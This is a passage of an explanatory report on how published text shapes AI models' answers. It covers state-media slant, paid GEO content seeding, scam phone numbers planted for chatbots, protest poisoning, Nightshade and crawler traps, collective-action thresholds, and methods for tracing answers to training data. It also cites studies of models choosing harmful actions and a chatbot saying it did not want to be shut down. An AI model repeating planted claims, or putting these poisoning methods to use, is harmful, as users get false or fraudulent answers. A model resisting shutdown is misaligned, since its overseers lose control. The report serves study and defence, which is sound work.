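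After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. All three sets of text raised the score, but scripted news raised it most. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still answered that it was autocratic. The effect also spread to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

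Commercial models might respond less strongly to the added articles. Llama 2's earlier training included very little Chinese text, so there was little to dilute the articles' effect. The articles also came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence than earlier text. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they say they cannot know how closely either experiment resembles commercial training.

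The fourth study looked for a similar pattern in commercial models by asking them the same questions in Chinese and English. If state-coordinated media had influenced a model, its Chinese answers should be more favourable to China's government, because a model draws more on text in the language of the question. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, both translated into the same language, without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, about what chance would produce, for questions unrelated to China.

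When another model judged the answers, larger models showed a bigger difference. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, half asked it to write something, often a school essay or work document, so a slant in the answers could reach people other than the user.

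In the sixth study, researchers asked four commercial models about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. They compared answers in that language with answers in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little between languages, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

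Only the Llama experiment shows that state-coordinated text can cause a model to answer more favourably, because it was the only study in which the researchers changed the training data. The comparisons of Chinese and English answers show that the language of a question affects the answer, but not why. Chinese speakers might write more favourably about their country without state direction, or developers might do more post-training in English. The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text they publish online. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six together.

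That conclusion about the direction of the effect is reasonable, but the size of the effect in commercial models remains unknown. A separate comparison suggests that a government has more influence over a model's answers if it controls the developer than if it controls only the press. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of the questions.

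### Influence with and without a target

Waight and colleagues believe that state media have so far influenced models by accident. The Pravda network may well have been trying to influence them, but there is much less evidence that it has changed what models say about well-covered subjects. This difference may partly reflect what researchers measured. Audits of Russian propaganda mostly looked for specific false claims and citations, while studies of Chinese state media looked for a general slant.

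A government that controls its country's press has practical advantages over a propaganda network that only adds text to the open web. The network's documents still compete with the rest of the web, but the government can also reduce the competing text by censoring people who would have written something different. It needs no special effort to reach crawlers, because its outlets usually publish their articles for free and other websites copy them.

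Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot on a subject, repeat key ideas in consistent wording, and write in a language that has little other text online and is spoken mainly in one country. Pravda's English articles meet the first condition and perhaps the second, but they compete with a huge amount of other English text. The language condition might also help explain the Latvian results, since Russian state-controlled outlets supply far more text in Russian than in Latvian.

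Research showing that media control can influence models gives governments another reason to expand it. Developers will find media control harder to counter than a network of known websites such as Pravda, whose domains they can block. Blocking every known Chinese government and news site would have removed only about 12% of the matching documents from CulturaX, and filtering cannot restore criticism that censors have kept off the web.

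## Marketing, fraud, protest and open persuasion

Groups other than governments publish text for models. Companies do it to sell things, criminals to steal, and protesters to damage AI products. Some writers also say openly that they hope models will learn from them.

### The Apollo-9 wristband

On 15 March 2026, World Consumer Rights Day, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) used its annual exposé of corporate wrongdoing to attack the GEO trade. An industry insider working with its reporters bought a program called Liqing on a shopping site. He used it to promote a fictional smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life".

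CCTV's account, reprinted in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, describes two tests that some English-language reports treated as one. The program first wrote more than ten articles and posted two on accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, he asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot repeated the invented features and recommended the wristband to older people, relying on an article posted that morning. This was an easy data void to fill because the question named the product.

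The insider then spent three days posting 11 articles, eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a customer's review. This time he asked for smart health bands without naming the Apollo-9, and two chatbots placed it near the top of their recommendations. This result is more impressive because the wristband had to compete with real products. It also fits the simulations by Chen and colleagues, in which several pages that seemed independent persuaded models far more often than one page did. But CCTV did not name the chatbots or say how many he had tried, so the broadcast can't be used to estimate how often such a campaign works.

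Cheng reports that ByteDance said such systems did not affect its chatbot Doubao, while Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply does not address the problem, because a model can reason well from false sources. After Liu and colleagues paid $14 for GEO, Doubao cited a post about a fictitious technique within two hours, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's reply.

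### How the GEO trade works

A GEO client supplies the product and the message. The GEO firm finds out what chatbots say, writes articles and decides where to place them. Some firms use programs like Liqing to automate the writing and posting. Other companies specialise in publishing articles, either through accounts on many platforms or on websites that sell space. Liqing's operator, whom CCTV identified only as Li, said that some previously unprofitable sites now publish hundreds of articles a day, charging a few dozen yuan per article. A chatbot may then find the same claim on a dozen sites, with no sign that one client paid for all the articles.

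Clients have to keep paying. The head of one GEO firm told CCTV that he had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get any of them into the top three on any platform. But he said that AI companies change their algorithms every week, so his firm must keep supplying new articles. *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* (Lv) reports that one provider charged 3,600 yuan ($522) a quarter for a single keyword and promised results within seven working days. China Media Project (2026) puts the most expensive three-month subscriptions at 32,800 yuan.

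Listed companies and their public relations firms also meet GEO vendors before announcing earnings to plan how chatbots will answer investors, according to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global. The vendors work out which questions investors are likely to ask, check the chatbots' current answers and publish articles that favour the client's version. For about 50,000 yuan a quarter, they promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the earnings will see that version. Vendors have no obvious way to prove this without seeing investors' conversations.

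Li said the practice spreads because every business wants to poison AI models but hopes its competitors won't, and that some pay to have false claims spread about a rival. Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, quotes him as saying on hidden camera, "We in the GEO industry are basically poisoning [AI]." More than ten Chinese firms have signed a pledge not to manipulate algorithms.

GEO can be done without deception. The research firm Analysys (易观分析), in *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026), advises companies to publish accurate, well-sourced information about their products and warns them against fake reviews and mass-produced filler. It gives the example of Huawei, whose technical white papers and annual sustainability reports supply chatbots with material on communications technology. Even when a company follows this advice, its rivals may find the resulting answers one-sided.

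Nobody seems to know how large the Chinese market is. Analysys estimates it at 250 million yuan in 2025, while Lv cites an estimate 140 times as large, 34.9 billion yuan, from another research firm, iiMedia. Analysys says most buying began in the fourth quarter, but even four such quarters would total only about a billion yuan. The firms must be counting different things. iiMedia says the market grew by 67% in 2025, whereas Analysys treats 2025 as the industry's first year.

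*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides, which some people take in the hope of improving their health, spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence both tools' answers.

The word "poisoning" also has political uses in China, because a government can present censorship as consumer protection if it calls unwelcome opinions poison. David Bandurski of the China Media Project notes that, four days before the broadcast, a senior political adviser listed "model poisoning" among the dangers of AI in the *People's Daily*, alongside "value infiltration", a phrase associated with supposedly hostile Western forces. Bandurski accepts that fake reviews harm consumers, but argues that such harms help to legitimise broader controls on information.

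### Fraud and the Dark Sourcery campaign

In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported that scammers were getting false customer-service contacts into answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. They named the campaign Dark Sourcery and published their findings on the Vigilance website. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) gives their count of 374 targeted brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. The count comes from the researchers' own detection system.

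The scammers publish large numbers of PDFs, reviews and fake support pages, many of them on government and university websites. Thousands of new posts appear every day, and archived copies can keep supplying the false numbers after a site deletes the originals. Someone who asks a chatbot how to change a flight may get the number of a fake call centre. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) explains that the person who answers offers to help, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would. The researchers stress that the scammers poisoned the sources the models draw on and did not hack the models themselves.

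Other security companies had already found the same kind of fraud. In December 2025 Aurascape described what it believed was the first real campaign of this type. An AI assistant gave Aurascape's researchers a scam number as the official Emirates reservations line, and the same number when they asked about booking with British Airways. In other tests, assistants gave the correct contact details but had also drawn on pages containing scam numbers. CYJAX found more than 154 web addresses posing as support pages for 14 airlines. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers.

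These companies sell protection against such threats, so they have an interest in making the threats look serious. None of the figures measures how often chatbots give out a false phone number or how many people have lost money. The basic finding is still credible, because several groups reached it separately and Aurascape described specific wrong answers.

The fraud works even when the airline is famous, possibly because many companies make their phone numbers hard to find. As a result, few genuine pages may answer a question like "What number do I call to change my flight?", even though millions mention the airline.

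When the researchers reported their findings, Google replied that misleading AI answers fell outside its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because its models' answers vary and the results could not be reproduced. This variation makes the fraud hard to measure, but it can still be profitable, because a scam number that appeared in only one in a hundred answers about a large airline could still bring in plenty of calls.

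### Protesters and crawler traps

Members of the Reddit community r/poison try to make AI models repeat nonsense. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) says the community gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. In their best-known success, members posted that the vice president had bitten Donald Trump, that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, and that the vice president was also dead. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim about Trump's death when people asked.

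Reddit took no action against the group because, a spokesperson said, "it is clearly satire". A human reader would surely agree, since the original post gives the vice president's age as 205 and cites an article written in red crayon. But the AI summary left out the jokes and kept the date and cause of death, so a user who saw only the summary could not tell that it came from satire.

The rabies story shows that protesters can affect an answer engine through search, at least temporarily, but not that they have damaged a model through training. Poison Fountain aims to do such damage by feeding crawlers deliberate errors. According to Futurism, its members work for major US AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* did not test whether these errors harm a model that trains on them, and there is reason to expect a weak effect. In the backdoor experiments, every poisoned document trained the model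 to give the same response to the same trigger. Errors about unrelated subjects don't reinforce one another like this, and correct text on each subject counteracts them.

Crawler traps have a more defensive purpose. Gergely Nagy built Iocaine, which sends crawlers that ignore robots.txt into an endless maze of garbage. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that he mainly wanted to help rights holders wall off their work, although he also hopes to poison the crawlers' data. He jokingly described the program as the "deadliest poison known to AI", a claim that cannot be checked. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, offers a milder version. Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* describes how it leads unauthorised crawlers through realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages, which wastes their computing resources.

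Artists have a similar tool for pictures. In a 2023 paper of the same name, Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced Nightshade, a program that changes an image in ways people barely notice but that teach a model the wrong association. For example, a picture still looks like a dog to a person, but a model trained on it learns to connect the word "dog" with features of a cat. The researchers needed fewer than 100 such images to corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open image generator at the time, responded to a chosen prompt. So few images can work because even a vast training set contains relatively few images of any one thing.

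Nightshade's creators wanted to make unlicensed images risky to train on, so that developers would have a reason to pay artists. Developers can instead try to remove the poison. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could strip out the changes. Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on image generators released by 2023, so their results don't show that it works on current ones. Nightshade probably poses little risk to a developer that knows about it and is willing to clean its data.

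### Civil disobedience, self-help and bystanders

Some supporters see poisoning as a form of civil disobedience. They argue that developers have copied people's work without asking, and that individuals have little chance of stopping them through the courts or by negotiation. In their view, spoiling the data is one of the few forms of pressure available to people without money or access to the companies. It is non-violent, and it does no harm to a developer who leaves the material alone.

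This last point is strongest for crawler traps. A site owner who refuses crawlers in robots.txt and feeds nonsense only to those that come anyway is defending their own property. The same reasoning covers an artist who alters pictures on their own website. It doesn't cover a false news story on Reddit, which any search system can retrieve, including one whose operator has respected every publisher's wishes.

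Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate models, giving the example of a cat that Google's AI Overviews described as wearing a top hat and speaking Cantonese. But he finds it hard to see such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a public act that breaks the law in order to change laws or policies. Protesters who poison data, however, usually act anonymously, their poison works best when nobody recognises it, and they may not be breaking any law.

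Harm to bystanders is a more serious objection. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns in its headline of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Customers inconvenienced by a strike know about it and can go elsewhere, but a person who receives a poisoned answer about a medicine doesn't know that anything is wrong. The damage is also likely to fall on the wrong people, because large developers can afford the best filters, while universities and small companies often rely on public training sets. As with seeded search results, people who can't pay for better models would probably suffer most.

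Protesters can reduce the harm by choosing absurd claims that nobody would act on, although the rabies story shows that an AI summary can make an absurd claim look like news. They can also use only traps that catch crawlers that ignore a site's rules. But a worse model harms its users before it harms its developer, and a protest meant to make AI products unreliable succeeds only by harming those users.

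### Algorithmic collective action

A group can also influence a model without making it worse for everyone else. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group needs to be. It considers a model that sorts examples into categories, such as a program that reads CVs and predicts each person's skills. Group members add the same signal to their CVs, perhaps an unusual character, and pair it with the label they want. If the plan works, the trained model will give that label to new CVs with the signal.

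Their theorem uses four quantities:

- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal.
- Δ measures how strongly that ordinary data favours a different label, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
- S is the group's success, meaning the probability that the model gives the wanted label to a new example once someone adds the signal to it.

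For a model that always picks the most probable label according to its training data, the theorem guarantees that:

S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α

The full version subtracts a further term for models that learn their training data imperfectly.

Suppose that a company trains on a million CVs and the group controls 1,000 of them, so α is 0.001. The group chooses a signal that appears in one ordinary CV in 10,000, so ξ is 0.0001. In the worst case, where all the ordinary CVs with the signal have a different label, Δ is 1 and the guarantee is:

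S ≥ 1 − 1 × 0.0001 × 0.999 / 0.001 ≈ 0.90

The group controls 0.1% of the data but is guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time, because its 1,000 CVs far outnumber the roughly 100 others that carry the signal. If the group had picked a signal that appears in one ordinary CV in 1,000, about 999 other CVs would carry it and the guaranteed success rate would fall to 0.1%. The group might still succeed, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

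The theorem makes the same comparison as the formula *n* / (*n* + *m*) for seeded text. If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is zero and, according to the theorem, a group of any size will succeed. With a real model, a small group can fail. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant a backdoor. The theorem assumes that the model has already learned the patterns in its data, but a real model has to see a pattern often enough to learn it.

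Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on tens of thousands of CVs from a website for freelancers. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times, and the results closely matched the predictions. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner later studied a more realistic system in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024). They simulated fans who add a little-known artist's song at carefully chosen points in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about as often in the data. Recommendations of other songs hardly changed, so this kind of campaign may do little harm to bystanders.

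A developer's choice of training method can help or hinder a group. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) found that a group's effective size depends heavily on the algorithm. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) found that differential privacy, which protects individuals by limiting how much any one person's data can affect a model, also makes collective action harder.

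These studies mostly concern systems that classify or recommend things. A language model's answer draws on many patterns at once, and post-training may change the response that a group has planted. The theorem therefore helps identify which signals are easy to plant, but it can't be used to predict how many posts would change a chatbot's answers.

### Writing openly for models

Some people openly write for AI models. The economist Tyler Cowen has said that he writes partly for AI readers, and the essayist Gwern Branwen has encouraged others to do the same. Gwern compares writing online to voting on what future models will be like, since models learn from published text and learn little about the values of people who publish nothing. Such writers usually sign their work, mean what they say, and aim to make models better informed or better behaved.

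What people write about AI could affect how models behave. A pretrained model learns how many kinds of characters act, including AI systems, and much of what people have written about AI describes machines that deceive or attack their makers. In *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025), the researcher Alex Turner argued that a model trained on such text may come to behave the same way. The suggested remedies are for developers to filter out these texts or add more examples of AI systems behaving well.

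Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether text about AI in the training data affects how models say they would act. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data with different amounts of this text, then asked the models what they would do in situations where an AI system could act well or badly. A model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well cut this to 9%, while adding documents about them behaving badly raised it. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

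This is good evidence that text about AI can affect a model's behavior, because the researchers changed the training data and compared the results. It is weaker evidence that one essayist can have that effect, because the researchers could add as many documents as they liked, whereas a single essay is a small part of what people have written about AI. The test also measured which actions the models chose in written scenarios, and a model may act differently in a real task.

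One way around the problem of scale is to produce a lot of text. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well. Few people will read that many novels, so the project's method resembles LLM grooming. But the project is public, and novels do not present their stories as fact. Users still have no more say in whether a model learns from these novels than from Pravda.

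## Tracing an answer back to a text and its author

Suppose an article calls a company's headphones the most reliable on the market, and a chatbot later recommends them. To show that the company manipulated the chatbot, an investigator needs separate evidence that the article was available to the model, that it changed the answer, and that the company placed it. The model may have learned from the article but recommended the headphones because of good reviews elsewhere, or an enthusiastic customer may have written the article.

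### Was the text available to the model?

A citation shows that an answer engine found a page, but not that the model used it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement it supports, since a model can answer from its weights and attach a plausible source. Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful in tests on questions based on Wikipedia. Training search agents to give correct answers did not make their citations more faithful.

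For text that a model may have learned in training, the most direct check is to search the training data. Researchers usually look for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens, shared between the answer and the data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open OLMo models. It compares an answer with all 3.2 billion documents in a model's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in 4.5 seconds on average.

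OLMoTrace is fast because its developers sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, like a dictionary. A single lookup then finds the longest match starting at a given point in the answer. The tool keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long passages with uncommon words, and retrieves up to ten documents containing each match. For most web documents, users can see the address of the original page, which gives them a starting point for finding the author.

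The developers warn that a match does not show that a document influenced the answer. Many documents may contain the same phrase, and the model could have produced it without any of them. Matching can also miss the real source if the wording differs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, but on those longer than about 15 tokens it often failed to rank the true source first, because each renamed variable broke the match.

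When the training data is secret, outsiders can try a completion test, which involves giving a model the opening of a text and checking whether it produces the rest. DFRLab did this with a Russian article. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a less strict version, which samples many continuations and measures how closely they resemble the original. This version requires only the model's outputs, so it works on closed models.

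Even an exact completion does not prove that a particular text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete exactly. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. Some passages had near copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed predictable patterns, such as counting. Removing partial matches as well cut the figure to about 1%. A long, distinctive completion is good evidence that the model learned from the text or something very close to it. But a model that can reproduce the headphone article may still recommend headphones for other reasons.

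### Did it change the answer?

A text changed an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. One way to look for this effect is to plant a unique marker in the text, such as an invented name, as the researchers did in their articles about made-up products. If the name has no other source and a chatbot repeats it, the answer almost certainly drew on the text, perhaps through another page that copied it. Some real campaigns contain accidental markers, such as a scam phone number that appears only on fake support pages. But a marker shows only where one detail came from. A chatbot that repeats an invented feature of the headphones might still have recommended them without the article.

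Another way to trace an answer to a text is to ask the same question before and after the text is published. One answer each time is not enough, because answers vary even when nothing has changed. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 responses from answer engines and found that two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) recommends repeated measurements for this reason.

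Suppose that the chatbot recommends the headphones in 12 of 40 runs before publication and 22 of 40 afterwards, a rise from 30% to 55%. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a real change, but its size is very uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

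(0.55 − 0.30) ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 40) ≈ 0.25 ± 0.21

The rise could therefore plausibly be from 4 to 46 percentage points. The evidence is also weaker if the researcher chose this product because its result stood out, since someone who tested 25 products would expect about one gap this large by chance.

The calculation treats each run as independent, but 40 runs on one afternoon may all use the same model version and search index, and they can miss day-to-day changes. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sampled three AI search platforms both every ten minutes and daily over nine days. Many apparent differences in how often the platforms cited particular websites were too small to distinguish from random variation.

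Even a real rise might have another cause. The operator may have updated the model or the search system, or a magazine may have praised the headphones in the same week. To check, a researcher can ask about a similar product whose maker published nothing. If recommendations of that product rose from 12 to 20 of 40 runs over the same period, the article probably accounts for little of the headphones' rise. For a stronger test, the researcher could prepare articles about several products and publish a random selection of them.

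These tests work better for retrieval than for training, because a new model will differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from the text.

### Retraining without the text

The most convincing test for the training route is to retrain the model without the text and compare the answers. This is expensive even for tiny models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked its method by training 270 models with different groups of data removed. Each had only 67 million parameters, and the same test would have been too expensive at a larger scale.

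Two models trained on the same data can answer differently because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the documents (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025, *MAGIC*). A researcher who retrains a model to test a text's effect must therefore either train several models with and without the text or keep every random choice the same.

The result also depends on how much text the researcher removes. If 20 articles make the same claim, deleting one may not change the model's answer, even though deleting all 20 would, so a researcher measuring a campaign's effect has to remove all its articles together. Even then, other text may support the same answer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences most relevant to the facts the first had learned, such as those naming both Paris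 and France. The second model failed to learn 261 of the roughly 660 facts but still got the rest right.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect of a text without retraining the model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. If document *z* had slightly more weight in training, an output *f* would change, per unit of added weight, by about:

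−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the list of the trained model's weights.
- f is the output of interest, expressed as a number, such as the probability that the model recommends the headphones.
- ∇f(θ) lists how fast f would change as each weight increased. The ᵀ means that this list is written as a row, so that the whole product comes out as a single number.
- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on document z, which is higher when the model predicts the document's words less well. ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast this loss would change as each weight increased.
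- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. It describes how the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from document z into an estimate of how far the weights would move, given the pull of all the other training text.

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

A model with a single weight shows how the formula works. Suppose training minimises the average of half the squared distance from the weight to each of 100 numbers, which sets the weight to their average, 4. To estimate the effect of adding the number 10, let f be the weight itself. Then ∇f is 1, H is 1 and ∇L is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives 6. Each number counts for 1/100 of the average, so the estimated change is 6/100, or 0.06. The true change is about 0.059, because the new average is 410/101.

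The calculation is much harder for a language model. With a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, so researchers must approximate it. They must also compute ∇L for every document they want to check. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some of the most influential texts. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss could go no lower, but developers usually stop before then. And because the formula describes the effect of a small change, it may be inaccurate for a large campaign.

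Influential texts may share little wording with the answer. Grosse and colleagues examined a chatbot's statement that it did not want its users to shut it down. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found was from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. An n-gram search would probably have missed it.

### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers test these methods by removing random parts of the training data, retraining the model and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. The usual score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the method put the changes in exactly the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance.

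The most accurate method, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate each document's influence. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on fine-tuning, and *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three methods that need less compute. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on models trained from scratch on arithmetic and web text. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster way to trace influence in pretraining, which learns to imitate the effects of training on different parts of the data.

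| Method | Training tested | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning, 2-billion-parameter Gemma | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning, GPT-2 | 0.98 | Quirke and colleagues |
| SOURCE | Fine-tuning, GPT-2 | 0.39 | Quirke and colleagues |
| EK-FAC | Fine-tuning, GPT-2 | 0.26 | Quirke and colleagues |
| TrackStar | Fine-tuning, GPT-2 | 0.18 | Quirke and colleagues |
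| MAGIC | 100 steps of pretraining, 152 million parameters | 0.86–0.99 | Lee and colleagues |
| MAGIC | Full pretraining, 86 million parameters | 0.17–0.22 | Lee and colleagues |
| STRIDE | Full pretraining, 1.38 billion parameters | 0.17 | Dagli and colleagues |

MAGIC's scores are nearly perfect for fine-tuning and for short stretches of pretraining, but low for full pretraining runs, which is where seeded web text usually enters. STRIDE's 0.17 was the best result in its comparison, which did not include MAGIC. MAGIC's similar scores on full runs each came from only 12 retrained models and could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual pieces of text did not carry over to another training run with different random choices, so even a correct finding that the headphone article influenced one model may not hold for the next version.

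Seeding campaigns make tracing harder by repeating the same claim. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so the researchers knew exactly which documents taught each fact. A tracing method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. The researchers greatly improved several methods by changing how the methods scored documents and by counting only the most relevant words in each document. But ordinary keyword search also did well, because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

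In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, influence functions did poorly at finding the source of a fact, even when removing the relevant sentences had made the model forget it. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. Many of the others mentioned only one part, but may still have helped the model learn the fact. The researchers warn that relying on these rankings could lead to "unwarranted blame".

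Some answers may have no single source. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many texts. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) points to evidence that some behaviour comes from overall patterns in the data. For such answers, measuring the effect of a whole group of texts may make more sense, as Waight and colleagues did with scripted Chinese news.

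### Who placed the text?

Investigators of influence campaigns use three kinds of evidence, which NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) calls technical, behavioural and contextual. Technical evidence includes domain registrations and servers. Behavioural evidence covers how the campaign operates, for example whether it posts the same material on several sites. Contextual evidence includes the political situation and who stands to gain.

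A domain record may show who registered a website and when, although many owners hide their names behind privacy services. Sites that share a server, hosting account or registration details may have the same operator. But unrelated sites often share cheap hosting, so one shared detail proves little. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) requires investigators to combine technical traces with behavioural and contextual evidence.

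These records are even less useful when a seeder posts on someone else's site. The domain record for a Reddit comment leads to Reddit, and only Reddit can see the account's email address and login history. If the seeder is a GEO firm, shared accounts and servers may identify the firm but not its client, because articles for all of the firm's clients could carry the same technical traces. *Analysing Multidisciplinary Approaches to Fight Large-Scale Digital Influence Operations* (2025) describes a similar market in ready-made tools and services for influence campaigns.

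Contracts and payment records can connect the seeder to the client. Clock Tower X's filings name Israel as the client and describe the work, which is much stronger evidence than a shared server. But most clients do not have to publish their contracts, and a payment to a marketing firm does not by itself show which articles the client paid for. An invoice listing the articles, or messages approving them, would show this more clearly.

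An investigator can also blame the wrong party. A rival could post crude praise of the headphones to make their maker look dishonest, and a retailer or fan could promote them without the maker's knowledge. In state campaigns, an operator may plant clues that point to another country. Because of such "false flag" operations, *Attributing Endless Mayfly*, a case study of a disinformation campaign, recommends combining several indicators and stating a level of confidence. NATO StratCom COE distinguishes degrees of state responsibility, since a government may run a campaign, pay for it or merely tolerate it. How much certainty a court would require is a separate question.

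### Who holds the evidence?

The developer of a closed model can search its training data, check which version of a page it collected and, at great cost, retrain the model without the text. If the developer also runs the answer engine, it can look up which pages a search returned and rerun the question with one page removed. Outsiders usually see only the answers and their citations. They can run completion tests and compare answers over time, but both give indirect evidence. Finding a page in Common Crawl does not show that the developer kept it in the training data.

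Publishing a model's weights only partly solves this problem. Quirke and colleagues point out that MAGIC and SOURCE need copies of the model saved during training, while the makers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the finished version. Outsiders can do more with a fully open model such as OLMo, but a text that influenced OLMo may not have influenced a closed model trained on different data. When ByteDance said that GEO systems did not affect Doubao, outsiders could test Doubao's answers but could not inspect the records that might confirm or refute the claim.

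Developers have much less advantage in identifying the author. Their records may show where a page came from, but hosting platforms hold the account details, and GEO firms know who paid them. Governments may have intelligence about foreign campaigns that they cannot publish. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* calls for more sharing between holders of classified or company-owned evidence and researchers who use public sources. Tracing an answer back to a client may therefore require records from several organisations, some of which have reasons to keep them private.

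## Whether publishing text counts as intervening in a model

Even when investigators can trace an answer to a planted text and its author, people may disagree about what the author did. A GEO firm can describe its work as publishing articles, while a chatbot's developer can call the same work interference with its product. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intervention", which has a technical meaning in the theory of causation, means something close to tampering in ordinary speech, and refers to a form of coercion in international law.

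### Intervention in the theory of causation

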